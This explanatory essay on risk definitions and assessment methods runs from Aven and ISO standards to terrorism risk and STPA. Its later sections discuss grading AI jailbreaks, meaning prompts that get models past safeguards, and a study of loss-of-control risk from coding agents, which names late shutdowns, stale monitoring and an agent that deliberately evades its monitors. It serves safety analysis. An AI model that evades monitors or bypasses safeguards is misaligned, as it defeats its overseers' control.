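The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for risk researchers, similarly distinguishes what risk is from how to measure it. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), a group of the society's members, followed the glossary in *Risk Analysis Foundations*. They listed seven acceptable definitions of risk, such as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and none mentions probability. Probability and expected harm are in a separate list of metrics, and the group wrote that none of these metrics is risk itself. The paper is not the society's official opinion, and not all of the group agreed with everything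 in it.

### Two estimates of one in a million

Suppose two companies each offer the health service a chatbot, and each puts the probability of a serious injury at one in a million per conversation. The first has been used in another region for five years, and its assessor has records of 50 million conversations and 50 serious injuries. The second is new, and its assessor chose a round number after getting very different estimates from colleagues.

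The expected harm is the same for both, at ten serious injuries a year. To show the difference, analysts can rate the strength of the knowledge behind each estimate. Aven and colleagues suggest considering four things:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Are the assumptions justified? | The version is the same and the patients are similar | Nobody has checked what patients will ask |
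| How much relevant data is there? | 50 million conversations | None from real use |
| Do the experts agree? | Yes, on the cause of most injuries | No, their estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million |
| Do they understand how harm happens? | Mostly | Hardly at all |
| Strength of knowledge | Strong | Weak |

The health service might accept the first estimate but ask for a supervised trial before relying on the second. Even a careful assessor may have little evidence about a new product, so a weak rating is not necessarily a criticism of the assessor.

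The difference also affects how much new evidence changes each estimate. Suppose each chatbot has another million conversations, in which three patients are seriously injured. The first assessor now has 53 injuries in 51 million conversations, so the estimate hardly changes. If the second assessor's guess counts as much as observing one injury in one million conversations, the new total is four injuries in two million, and the estimate doubles to two in a million.

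Aven argues for a separate rating because an assessor's spread of belief over possible frequencies also depends on assumptions. Kaplan and Garrick already had analysts give such a spread, and a statistician might think this makes the rating unnecessary, since the second assessor's spread would be much wider. But if the first company replaces its language model in January, the calculation will still give a narrow range, even though the records describe the old system. The assessor could add a probability that the new model is worse, but would have to base it on further assumptions, and Aven thinks it is impossible in practice to remove them all. A rating of strong, moderate or weak is crude, but it at least prompts the assessor to say what the number depends on.

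### Surprises

Kaplan and Garrick would cover events that nobody has thought of with their "other" line. Aven counts such events as part of the risk even if no one's description includes them, because the events (A) and consequences (C) in his definition are those that may actually happen. He sees no need to quantify everything and considers precise figures for extremely uncertain matters meaningless.

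Aven and colleagues look for surprises partly in the background knowledge, K. An analyst's probability holds only if the assumptions in K are true, but the decision-maker faces the consequences whether or not they are true, and should treat each assumption as a possible source of risk. Suppose the one-in-a-million estimate assumes that pharmacists will catch half of the dangerous drug combinations. If pharmacies start dispensing medicines from automatic lockers, injuries could double without any change to the chatbot.

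Aven and colleagues also recommend preparing for events that nobody predicted, either through robust decisions, which work acceptably under many assumptions, or through adaptive ones, which start with an action, monitor its effects and adjust. The health service could open the chatbot to one town first, keep enough nurses on the telephone line to take over, and investigate near misses. This works best when harm shows up quickly, but a chatbot that discouraged patients from cancer screening might look safe for years.

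Aven and colleagues acknowledge that a robustness analysis can miss an important danger because it reflects what people currently know. They call the assessment of surprises "a huge research challenge". In *Conceptualizing and characterizing risk*, Aven (2026) still makes surprises central and criticises economists for describing risk through measures such as expected values and variance.

### The same average with a different spread

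*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to AI and examines tests for bias in hiring software. The paper uses a measure called disparate impact, the selection rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured. If an employer selects 20 of 100 Black applicants and 25 of 100 white applicants, the score is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a score below 0.8 counts as discrimination.

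Suppose a hiring tool discriminates when its score is below 0.8. One tool scores 0.85 for every vacancy, while another scores 0.95 for half of them and 0.75 for the rest. Both average 0.85, but only the second discriminates, in half of the vacancies. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped curves that both average 0.85. A score below 0.8 is over 60% more likely under the wider curve. When the average is 0.75, already in the harmful range, a wider spread makes harm less likely because more of the scores land above 0.8.

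Few published evaluations would reveal the difference. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 of 21 fairness metrics for hiring tools measure only how severe the unfairness is. Researchers reported 21 of 28 sets of results as single figures, with no indication of how much they varied.

They then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked real résumés with invented names, so that equally qualified applicants appeared to differ in race and gender. For one model, GritLM, they compared white men with Black men among the top 50 candidates. The average score was 0.76, but individual scores ranged from 0.04 to 1. The model discriminated in 55% of cases by the 0.8 rule, and in 21% by another common threshold, 0.666, which is based on statistical significance.

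Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as epistemic uncertainty, and suggest saying that the probability of harm is between about 20% and 57%. But the rankings are the same under both thresholds, and much of the disagreement is about what to call discrimination, which more data on the model may not resolve. Wilson and colleagues also rate their knowledge as weak because the experiment simplified real hiring and no human recruiter reviewed the rankings. These limitations have more to do with what will happen in practice than the choice of threshold does.

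A risk curve would also distinguish the two hiring tools, so Aven's definition isn't needed for that. His approach adds a warning about weak knowledge, which the 55% figure couldn't convey however precise it was.

### Can this definition rank options?

Aven rejects some rival definitions because they can't be used to compare options. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, for example, defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Aven objects that if risk is an event, nobody can call it high or low. Critics can make a similar objection to (A, C, U). If the health service lists the events, consequences and uncertainties for a chatbot and for a nurse-staffed telephone line, it still doesn't know which is safer.

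Aven replies that risk assessments need probabilities but the general concept of risk does not. The health service would compare the two descriptions, which include probabilities (P) as well as background knowledge (K).

This answers the objection to the definition, but ranking remains difficult. Suppose the chatbot's expected harm is ten serious injuries a year, based on weak knowledge, and the telephone line's is twelve, based on strong knowledge. The weak rating is a reason to doubt that the chatbot is less harmful, but it does not measure that doubt in injuries. Aven and colleagues leave this judgement to the managers, who should choose metrics that suit the decision and then look beyond the results, but two sensible managers could do this and still choose differently.

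A fixed rule for weighing uncertainty would make decisions more consistent, but it could be unfair to new systems. Wilson and colleagues propose a one-page AI Risk Report Card, and their example combines moderate harm and high uncertainty into a rating of "very high risk". They have not yet tested whether the card helps people decide. A system that people know little about may turn out to be safer than expected, as well as more dangerous. A new medical chatbot might injure three patients a year rather than ten, but a service that always treated uncertainty as danger would not use it and so would never find out.

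### Whose objectives count

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which also leaves out probability. The definition covers gains as well as losses because it is meant to help organisations pursue their aims, and the same uncertainty can help or hurt them. If twice as many patients as expected use the chatbot, nurses will have more time for other work, but more patients will get wrong answers. A manager has to consider both effects to judge whether the launch is a good idea.

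ISO describes the standard as guidelines for "managing risk faced by organizations". The company that sells the chatbot may keep a risk register, a list of things that could affect its objectives. Suppose the contract earns £3 million a year, and two of the ten injured patients sue and receive £50,000 each. The injuries then appear in the register as a £100,000 cost, which is small next to the contract. Insurance would remove almost all of that cost from the register, but the same ten patients would still end up in hospital. They may never have chosen the chatbot, because the health service closed the telephone line they used to call.

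If the company made patient safety one of its objectives, all ten injuries would count, including those that never lead to a claim. But the company decides whether to do so. Aven asks whether there would be no risk if nobody had defined any objectives. In *On how to understand and express enterprise risk* (2011), Eyvind Aven and Terje Aven also questioned basing risk on defined objectives.

Aven's preferred definition refers to the consequences of an activity for something that humans value. That includes a patient's health, whatever the company's aims are, although the definition doesn't determine how to weigh health against nurses' time or money. Aven and colleagues allow that the ISO definition can be read as a special case of theirs, with objectives as the reference point. In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* (2019), Aven and a colleague complained that ISO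 31000 was gaining influence despite strong criticism of its quality.

### The European standard for AI risk

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI, with guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. It takes its definition of risk from ISO 31000, so the risks AI brings an organisation can have "positive or negative consequences on objectives". ISO/IEC also advise organisations to consider a system's effects on people outside the organisation, and to seek dialogue with diverse groups because those effects may be far-reaching. They warn in a note that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion.

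The confusion soon became a practical problem in Europe. In February 2024, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as *Information technology* (2024). But the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the EU wanted standards that companies could follow to show that they comply with it. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of European Commission slides from May 2024, contrasted the Act's definition with the "effect of uncertainty" type. The Commission's analysts found ISO/IEC 23894 out of line with the Act because it defined risk differently, focused on organisations rather than products, and gave guidance where the Act needed requirements.

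The joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI decided to write its own standard rather than develop one jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee set up separate groups to work on terminology, what makes a risk acceptable, and how the standard would fit with existing frameworks.

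The resulting draft, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), uses the definition of risk from Guide 51, the guide for safety standards. Its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", almost the exact phrase ISO uses to describe the purpose of ISO 31000. The draft covers ISO 31000 in a separate annex.

However, the draft changes Guide 51's definition of harm to injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to one of these. Interference doesn't have to leave anyone worse off, and the person affected doesn't have to know about it. If the chatbot revealed a patient's HIV status to her employer, that could count as harm even if the employer did nothing and she never found out.

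The draft is not yet a standard. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. CEN opened it to comments from its national members on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. The planned publication date is 30 March 2027.

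A draft standard can be rejected, as a related one on quality management was in its first vote, after attracting 1,288 comments. It was published in October 2026, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month, describes it as the only standard published so far of those the Commission requested for high-risk AI. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, so a patients' group that objected to the definition of harm, for example, might have to wait for a second edition.

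The draft again raises the question of whose objectives count, because it requires companies that provide AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. It ties acceptability to "the current values of society" and recommends seeking the views of those affected, but the chatbot company would still decide what level is acceptable. The people who write the standards also have influence. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about their work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

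## Risk when someone is trying to cause the harm

A person who wants to do damage may change his plans in response to a precaution. If the health service locks down its drug database, he can attack the booking system instead, or wait until the only technician who understands the lock is on holiday. Accidents don't adapt like this. If the service corrects its chatbot's advice about warfarin, the chatbot won't start giving worse advice about chest pain as a result.

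Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to future attacks. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor*, an article about terrorism, points out that groups such as Al Qaeda keep devising new attacks and varying their tactics and targets, which limits how useful probabilities based on their past attacks can be. A record with no attacks is also hard to interpret. If nobody has attacked the health service's website in five years, its defences may be good, or it may have held nothing worth stealing until the chatbot began to collect medical histories.

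Security analysts prefer to start from things they can examine before any attack. They list the assets, meaning anything worth protecting, such as patients' records or a correct table of doses. Then they list the threats to those assets and the vulnerabilities that would let an attacker succeed. A weak password matters little if the computer holds nothing worth protecting or if no outsider can reach it. These lists don't show whether anyone will attack, so most methods add an estimate of likelihood.

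### A security assessment step by step

NIST turned this way of thinking into a procedure in SP 800-30. An organisation prepares for the assessment, conducts it, and then maintains it, which means updating it as systems and threats change. Preparation mostly consists of deciding what the assessment is for, which systems it covers and over what period. SaltyCloud's *How to Implement NIST SP 800-30, Complete Guide for 2025*, a software vendor's guide, sets out the tasks in the middle step. For the campaigner who writes false vaccination advice for the chatbot to find, they might go as follows:

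1. Identify the sources of threats and what they might do. The source is the campaigner, and the threat event is the publication of the false page.
2. Identify vulnerabilities and "predisposing conditions", which are features of the setting that make damage more or less likely. The vulnerability is that no part of the system checks where a page came from. A predisposing condition is that patients trust anything with the health service's name on it.
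3. Estimate how likely the event is to happen and to do damage, and how bad the damage would be.
4. Record the resulting risk, so that managers can compare it with others.

The Art of Service's *Likelihood and Impact Determination* splits likelihood into two parts. The assessor first judges how likely an enemy is to start an attack, based on the enemy's capability, intent and targeting (how far it has singled out this organisation). The campaigner can write a web page, wants to mislead people and has the health service in mind, so an attempt is very likely. The assessor then judges how likely the attempt is to do damage, given the vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions. If the chatbot takes most of its vaccination advice from approved leaflets, that likelihood may be low. The assessor combines the two judgements into an overall likelihood, which here might be moderate.

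A criminal gang that could alter the drug database might also be rated moderate overall, but for the opposite reason. It is unlikely to choose this health service, but likely to succeed if it does. The separate estimates help the managers choose a remedy. Checking the origin of web pages would make the campaigner's attempts less likely to work, though he would probably keep trying. The service could guard against the gang by keeping a copy of the database offline, which would reduce both the damage from an attack and what the gang could gain from blackmail.

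Assessors usually express these judgements in words. Rolling Thunder Security gives NIST's five levels, from very low to very high, with the scores 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. An impact of 2 means limited adverse effects, and 10 means catastrophic ones. The scores only rank the levels, so a catastrophe is not necessarily five times as bad as a limited effect. Many organisations then look up the risk in a risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity, which also has problems.

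### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which of thousands of ports, power stations and other sites to protect first. Words like "moderate" don't help much with a list that long. Several of the methods that American officials used to set priorities relied on a formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

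Threat is the probability of an attack in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Multiplying the three gives expected harm, with the probability of harm split into threat and vulnerability.

Suppose the health service is worried about attacks on two systems. An attacker who altered the drug database could injure 200 patients before anyone noticed. An attacker who shut down the booking system would delay treatment and injure ten.

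| Target | Threat (chance of an attack in a year) | Vulnerability (chance that it succeeds) | Consequence (patients injured) | Risk (expected injuries a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug database | 0.2 | 0.1 | 200 | 4 |
| Booking system | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 |

The booking system is more likely to be attacked and easier to break into, but the drug database has the higher risk. If the service can afford to protect only one, the database has priority under the formula.

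Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticised the formula in Cox (2008), *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. One of his objections is that multiplying the averages of the three factors ignores any correlation between them. Correlation is normal with attackers, because they prefer to strike when defences are weak and the damage will be greatest.

Suppose that in half of all years, a gang that knows of a flaw in the booking software attacks when the wards are full. In the other years, only amateurs try to attack.

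| Booking system | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years with the gang | 0.9 | 0.7 | 18 | 11.34 |
| Years without it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 5.68 |

The average threat, vulnerability and consequence are the same as before, so their product is still 2. But the true expected harm is the average of the last column, which is 5.68 injuries a year. If the figures for the drug database do not vary in this way, the booking system is the greater risk and the formula's ranking of the two targets is wrong.

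A defender of the formula can answer that the analyst used the wrong averages. Vulnerability is supposed to be the chance that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and most attacks occur in the gang's years. Calculated that way, vulnerability is 0.64, the average consequence of a successful attack is 17.75, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.64 × 17.75 = 5.68. The formula is then correct by definition. In practice, though, an organisation may ask its intelligence staff about threats, its engineers about weaknesses and its doctors about injuries, and none of them will know that their answers should depend on the others'.

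### The dispute over terrorism risk

A committee of the US National Research Council argued that assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks, or using the event trees that engineers use for reactors, is problematic because terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues, in an article reprinted in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defended probabilistic risk assessment against the committee. They acknowledged its limitations and wanted people to test other methods alongside it, but considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also saw no fundamental difference between probabilities for terrorists and for machines, since both depend on what the analyst knows.

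There is a good case for this view. Kaplan and Garrick, too, treated probability as a degree of belief, and an analyst can hold a degree of belief about whether a terrorist will attack as well as about whether a valve will fail. Governments also can't avoid making such judgments. An official who pays for guards at ports but not at stadiums has in effect judged that ports are in more danger or matter more, and writing the probabilities down lets other people dispute them.

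Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the information that matters is what the attacker will have, and the analyst may lack it. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may even use the analyst's own results. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorist avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the one in the middle, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening.

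Keeping the ranking secret would not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans and cares only about success. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or split it, cutting deaths to 200,000 at either target.

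An ordinary analysis predicts plan B, so the defender puts all available resources into defending against it. That is the best choice if the attacker learns nothing more. But suppose he can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to plan A, which has a 30% chance of working and so adds 12 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3) to his overall chance of success. The middle column below restates Brown and Cox's result as expected deaths, and the other columns follow from the same assumptions.

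| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker can test plan B | Attacker can test both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Everything against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out can't tell which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting the budget. But if the attacker learns nothing, splitting it leads to twice as many expected deaths as the best defence.

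Brown and Cox also concluded that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, but on their figures the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% when the attacker can test neither of his two plans to 72% when he can test both. An attacker who can test both will give up if neither works, which happens 28% of the time, but the attacks he abandons would have failed anyway.

Their last example uses historical data, which might seem safer to rely on than opinion. It involves two types of attack, A and B, and two groups of attackers.

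| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Type A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers nearly always used it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against them. If that drives the attackers to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. So the 46% success rate in past attacks is a bad forecast of what would happen under the new defences. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers would choose the harder method 1,000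 times out of 1,011. A real defender would want to know, since the attackers might place more value on the targets of type A attacks.

Ezell and another member of the original group answered in a letter, which Brown and Cox quoted in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). They said that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations the group had already identified, that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

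They were right about both, but a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not how often it fails in practice, which someone with a budget to spend needs to know. Neither side had much data on this. Ezell cited a US military programme for forecasting crises, which had a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the programme, which found that a naive model could come close to that standard largely by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict.

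The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accepted some uses of probability. Their own examples start from figures of 30% and 60%, and they agreed that analysts could use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker might learn. In Cox's preferred alternative, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. This deals with attackers who adapt, but the defender needs a good idea of what they want, because a blackmailer, a foreign spy and a bored teenager could each respond differently to the same new lock.

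### What vulnerability scores measure

Terrorist attacks are rare, but people constantly try to break into computers, and security firms can count many of the attempts. It may therefore be possible to measure how likely an attack on software is, although the most widely used score doesn't measure this.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit (whether the attacker needs a password, for example) and on how much exploiting it would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, says this score measures severity, not risk. A flaw that is easy to exploit and would do severe damage can score 9.8 even if no attacker has ever used it. The basic score also does not depend on what the system is for, so the same flaw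 would score the same in a waiting-room television and in a morphine pump, although users can adjust the score for their own circumstances.

People often misread the score as risk because it is a single number that seems to rank flaws by urgency. FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses a statistical model and data on the flaw and on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose one flaw in the health service's software has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1%, and another has a score of 6.5 and a probability of 60%. Most managers would fix the second flaw first. But EPSS does not measure damage, and its probability refers to an attack on anybody, anywhere, so the health service still has to work out what an attack would do to its own patients.

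The difference between severity and risk matters most when an organisation has more flaws than it can fix at once. Suppose 1,000 known flaws affect the health service, and 400 of them have a CVSS score of 7 or more, which counts as high or critical. Suppose also that attackers will exploit 14 of the 1,000 (1.4%). Even if all 14 are among the 400, a team that urgently fixes all 400 will do 386 of those repairs on flaws that nobody attacks.

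Even a share of 1.4% would not be entirely reassuring. If the number of known flaws doubled and the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would double too.

The other 986 flaws are not necessarily harmless. Some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers may leave a flaw alone only because most organisations have already fixed it. Because EPSS scores are public, flaws with low scores would also become more attractive to attackers if everyone stopped repairing them. This is another example of Brown and Cox's self-defeating forecast. With thousands of attackers and frequent updates, the scores can at least be adjusted as attackers change their behaviour, whereas a forecast of a single terrorist attack cannot be corrected in this way.

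Microsoft once used a scoring method called DREAD, which mixed severity and likelihood. Assessors scored each flaw on damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averaged the scores. Microsoft had stopped using it by 2008 because people gave the same flaw very different scores and argued about them. Discoverability caused particular trouble because a low score for a hard-to-find flaw would pull down the average and encourage people to leave the flaw unrepaired, even though somebody might later find it. Some users of DREAD gave every flaw the highest score for discoverability, so the category no longer helped them tell flaws apart.

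### Grading jailbreaks

AI developers now face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. One jailbreak might produce a rude poem, while another might help a criminal break into a hospital. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that nobody will eliminate jailbreaks, so organisations need a standard way to describe their severity and decide which to deal with first.

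In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, proposed such a scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the scale with CVSS and reported that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ease of deployment affects how likely an attack is, but none of the three is itself a likelihood.

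They resemble three of the four in a draft that the AI developer Anthropic published in July 2026. Export controls had interrupted the release of its model Claude Fable 5, and Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the episode had exposed the lack of a consistent approach to jailbreaks across the industry. Anthropic worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic scores them on four axes:

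- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

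The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding scores on a scale like that is close to multiplying. If each extra point on an axis stood for three times as much danger, two extra points would stand for nine times as much, so the sum resembles threat × vulnerability × consequence. Both methods can give very different risks the same score. With invented scores, for example, a jailbreak that helps experts to do one terrible thing (4 + 0 + 1 + 1) gets the same total as one that gives slight help with many tasks (1 + 2 + 1 + 2). Anthropic allows assessors to raise a level when the total understates the danger, for instance if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in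 widely used software. They may not lower a level. This rule is cautious, but if assessors use it often, more jailbreaks will be rated at the high levels, and those levels will become less useful for setting priorities.

The scale does not include likelihood as a probability. The last two axes relate to how soon a jailbreak could lead to a real attack, but the score does not estimate how many people would try to use it, how often, or against whom. Discoverability raises the same difficulty Microsoft had with DREAD. Anthropic scores a technique as zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but one leak could change that score overnight.

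Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had allowed a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone used a jailbreak to get the same result today, the model would be doing the same thing, but the gain would be zero and the level CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

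So the rating measures how much danger a jailbreak adds rather than the total danger. This makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the ratings of jailbreaks for Fable 5 would fall even though attackers everywhere would be better equipped.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests that measure only what a model can do. Researchers have put much work into dangerous capabilities that never became practical threats. The paper recommends that assessors also examine the conditions in which attackers operate and the impact an attack would have, and applies this approach to language models that act as cybersecurity assistants. For a jailbreak, assessors would ask whether real criminals lack the skill the model supplies. If the obstacle is instead laundering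 a ransom, a model that writes better attack software may change little.

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, so it could not rate a jailbreak that made the health service's chatbot describe how to take a fatal overdose. A broader scale for jailbreaks could include that jailbreak, but it would still leave out the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin, because she asked an honest question and had no safeguard to bypass. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that threat scoring is the wrong tool for harms that the model itself causes.

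## Risk as a failure to control hazards

No attacker was involved when the woman bled after taking ibuprofen with her warfarin, and the accident could have happened without a fault in any part of the service. Suppose she told the chatbot about the warfarin in March, but the service deletes conversations after a week to protect patients' privacy. In April she asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a sore back, and the chatbot gives an answer that is correct for most adults. She buys the tablets in a supermarket, where no pharmacist asks about her other medicines. She ends up in hospital even though the privacy rule, the chatbot and the supermarket all worked as intended.

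Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that such accidents have become more important as software has made systems more complex. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one on the Washington State ferries. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferry's movement triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off at the other end. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

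In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) examines a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the liquid they used reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the way to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Scientists had once shown that the liquid and the catalyst did not react, but the composition of the catalyst had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

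Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while certain constraints hold, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when the people and devices that should enforce the constraints do not, whether because a part breaks or for some other reason. She defines risk by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints" rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

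### STPA on the chatbot

Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps.

The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything that the people involved are unwilling to accept. For the health service, one loss is the death or injury of a patient. Then they look for hazards. Leveson and Thomas use this word more narrowly than Guide 51 does, for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. "The model invents facts" would not qualify, because it names a cause inside one component. Two hazards that would qualify are:

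- A patient has advice from the service that conflicts with her medicines or her condition.
- A patient with symptoms of an emergency is waiting for the service when she should be on her way to hospital.

Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint. The service must not give a patient advice that conflicts with her medicines or her condition. If it does, a second constraint requires the service to find out and warn her before she comes to harm. The health service currently has no way to do this, so the analysis has already revealed a gap.

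The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom. Managers set rules for the technical team, the team writes the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot advises patients or passes them to a nurse. Commands go down the diagram and information goes up. Each controller acts on a model of what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, and accidents often happen because that model is wrong. In April, the chatbot's information about the woman did not include warfarin. The diagram would also show that the hospital doctors who treated her bleed had no way to report it to the technical team.

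In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command to hand a conversation over to a nurse.

| The command is | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The chatbot keeps a patient on warfarin who asks about painkillers | It must hand over every question about medicines from a patient on a blood thinner |
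| Given when it should not be | The chatbot hands over a patient with chest pain when no nurse is on duty | It must send patients with chest pain straight to emergency care |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot hands over a patient after telling her that ibuprofen is fine | It must not comment on a medicine before a handover |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The chatbot takes the conversation back before the nurse has checked the patient's prescriptions | Only the nurse may end a handover |

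Analysts who consider all four types, which Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete", can still overlook a command, or a situation in which it is dangerous. For example, the table will contain nothing about breastfeeding mothers if nobody thinks of them.

The last step is to work out why an unsafe control action might occur. The chatbot might fail to hand over the patient who takes warfarin because the service deleted her earlier conversation, because she typed a brand name it did not recognise, or because the technical team told it to hand over fewer patients after complaints from overworked nurses. It might also hand her over correctly, but the queueing software might then lose her. Each explanation suggests a remedy. For example, the deleted conversation would matter much less if the chatbot asked all patients about their other medicines before discussing a new one.

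None of the steps requires a probability. The analysts assume the worst case, so they keep an unsafe control action on the list even if it seems unlikely or an existing safeguard should catch it. This prevents them from dismissing a danger because of a bad estimate, but it also makes the lists long.

### Trials on AI systems

The most detailed recent trial concerns AI agents that write code inside the company that built them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a typical leading developer, and assumed that it already monitors its agents and reviews their code. They applied STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in published plans and one for finding ways in which ordinary variations in people's work can add up to danger. Among their findings were these:

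- Safety staff may correctly decide to shut down an agent but do so too late, because the alert was stuck in a queue or because approval took time.
- Published policies name someone who can widen the use of a model early, but nobody who can narrow it again.
- When a new model replaces an old one overnight, the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- Reviewers read the agent's own explanation alongside its code, and may end up confirming the explanation when they should be judging the code.

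Testing only the model would reveal none of these. But Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company and could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. Their method for studying ordinary variation also assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

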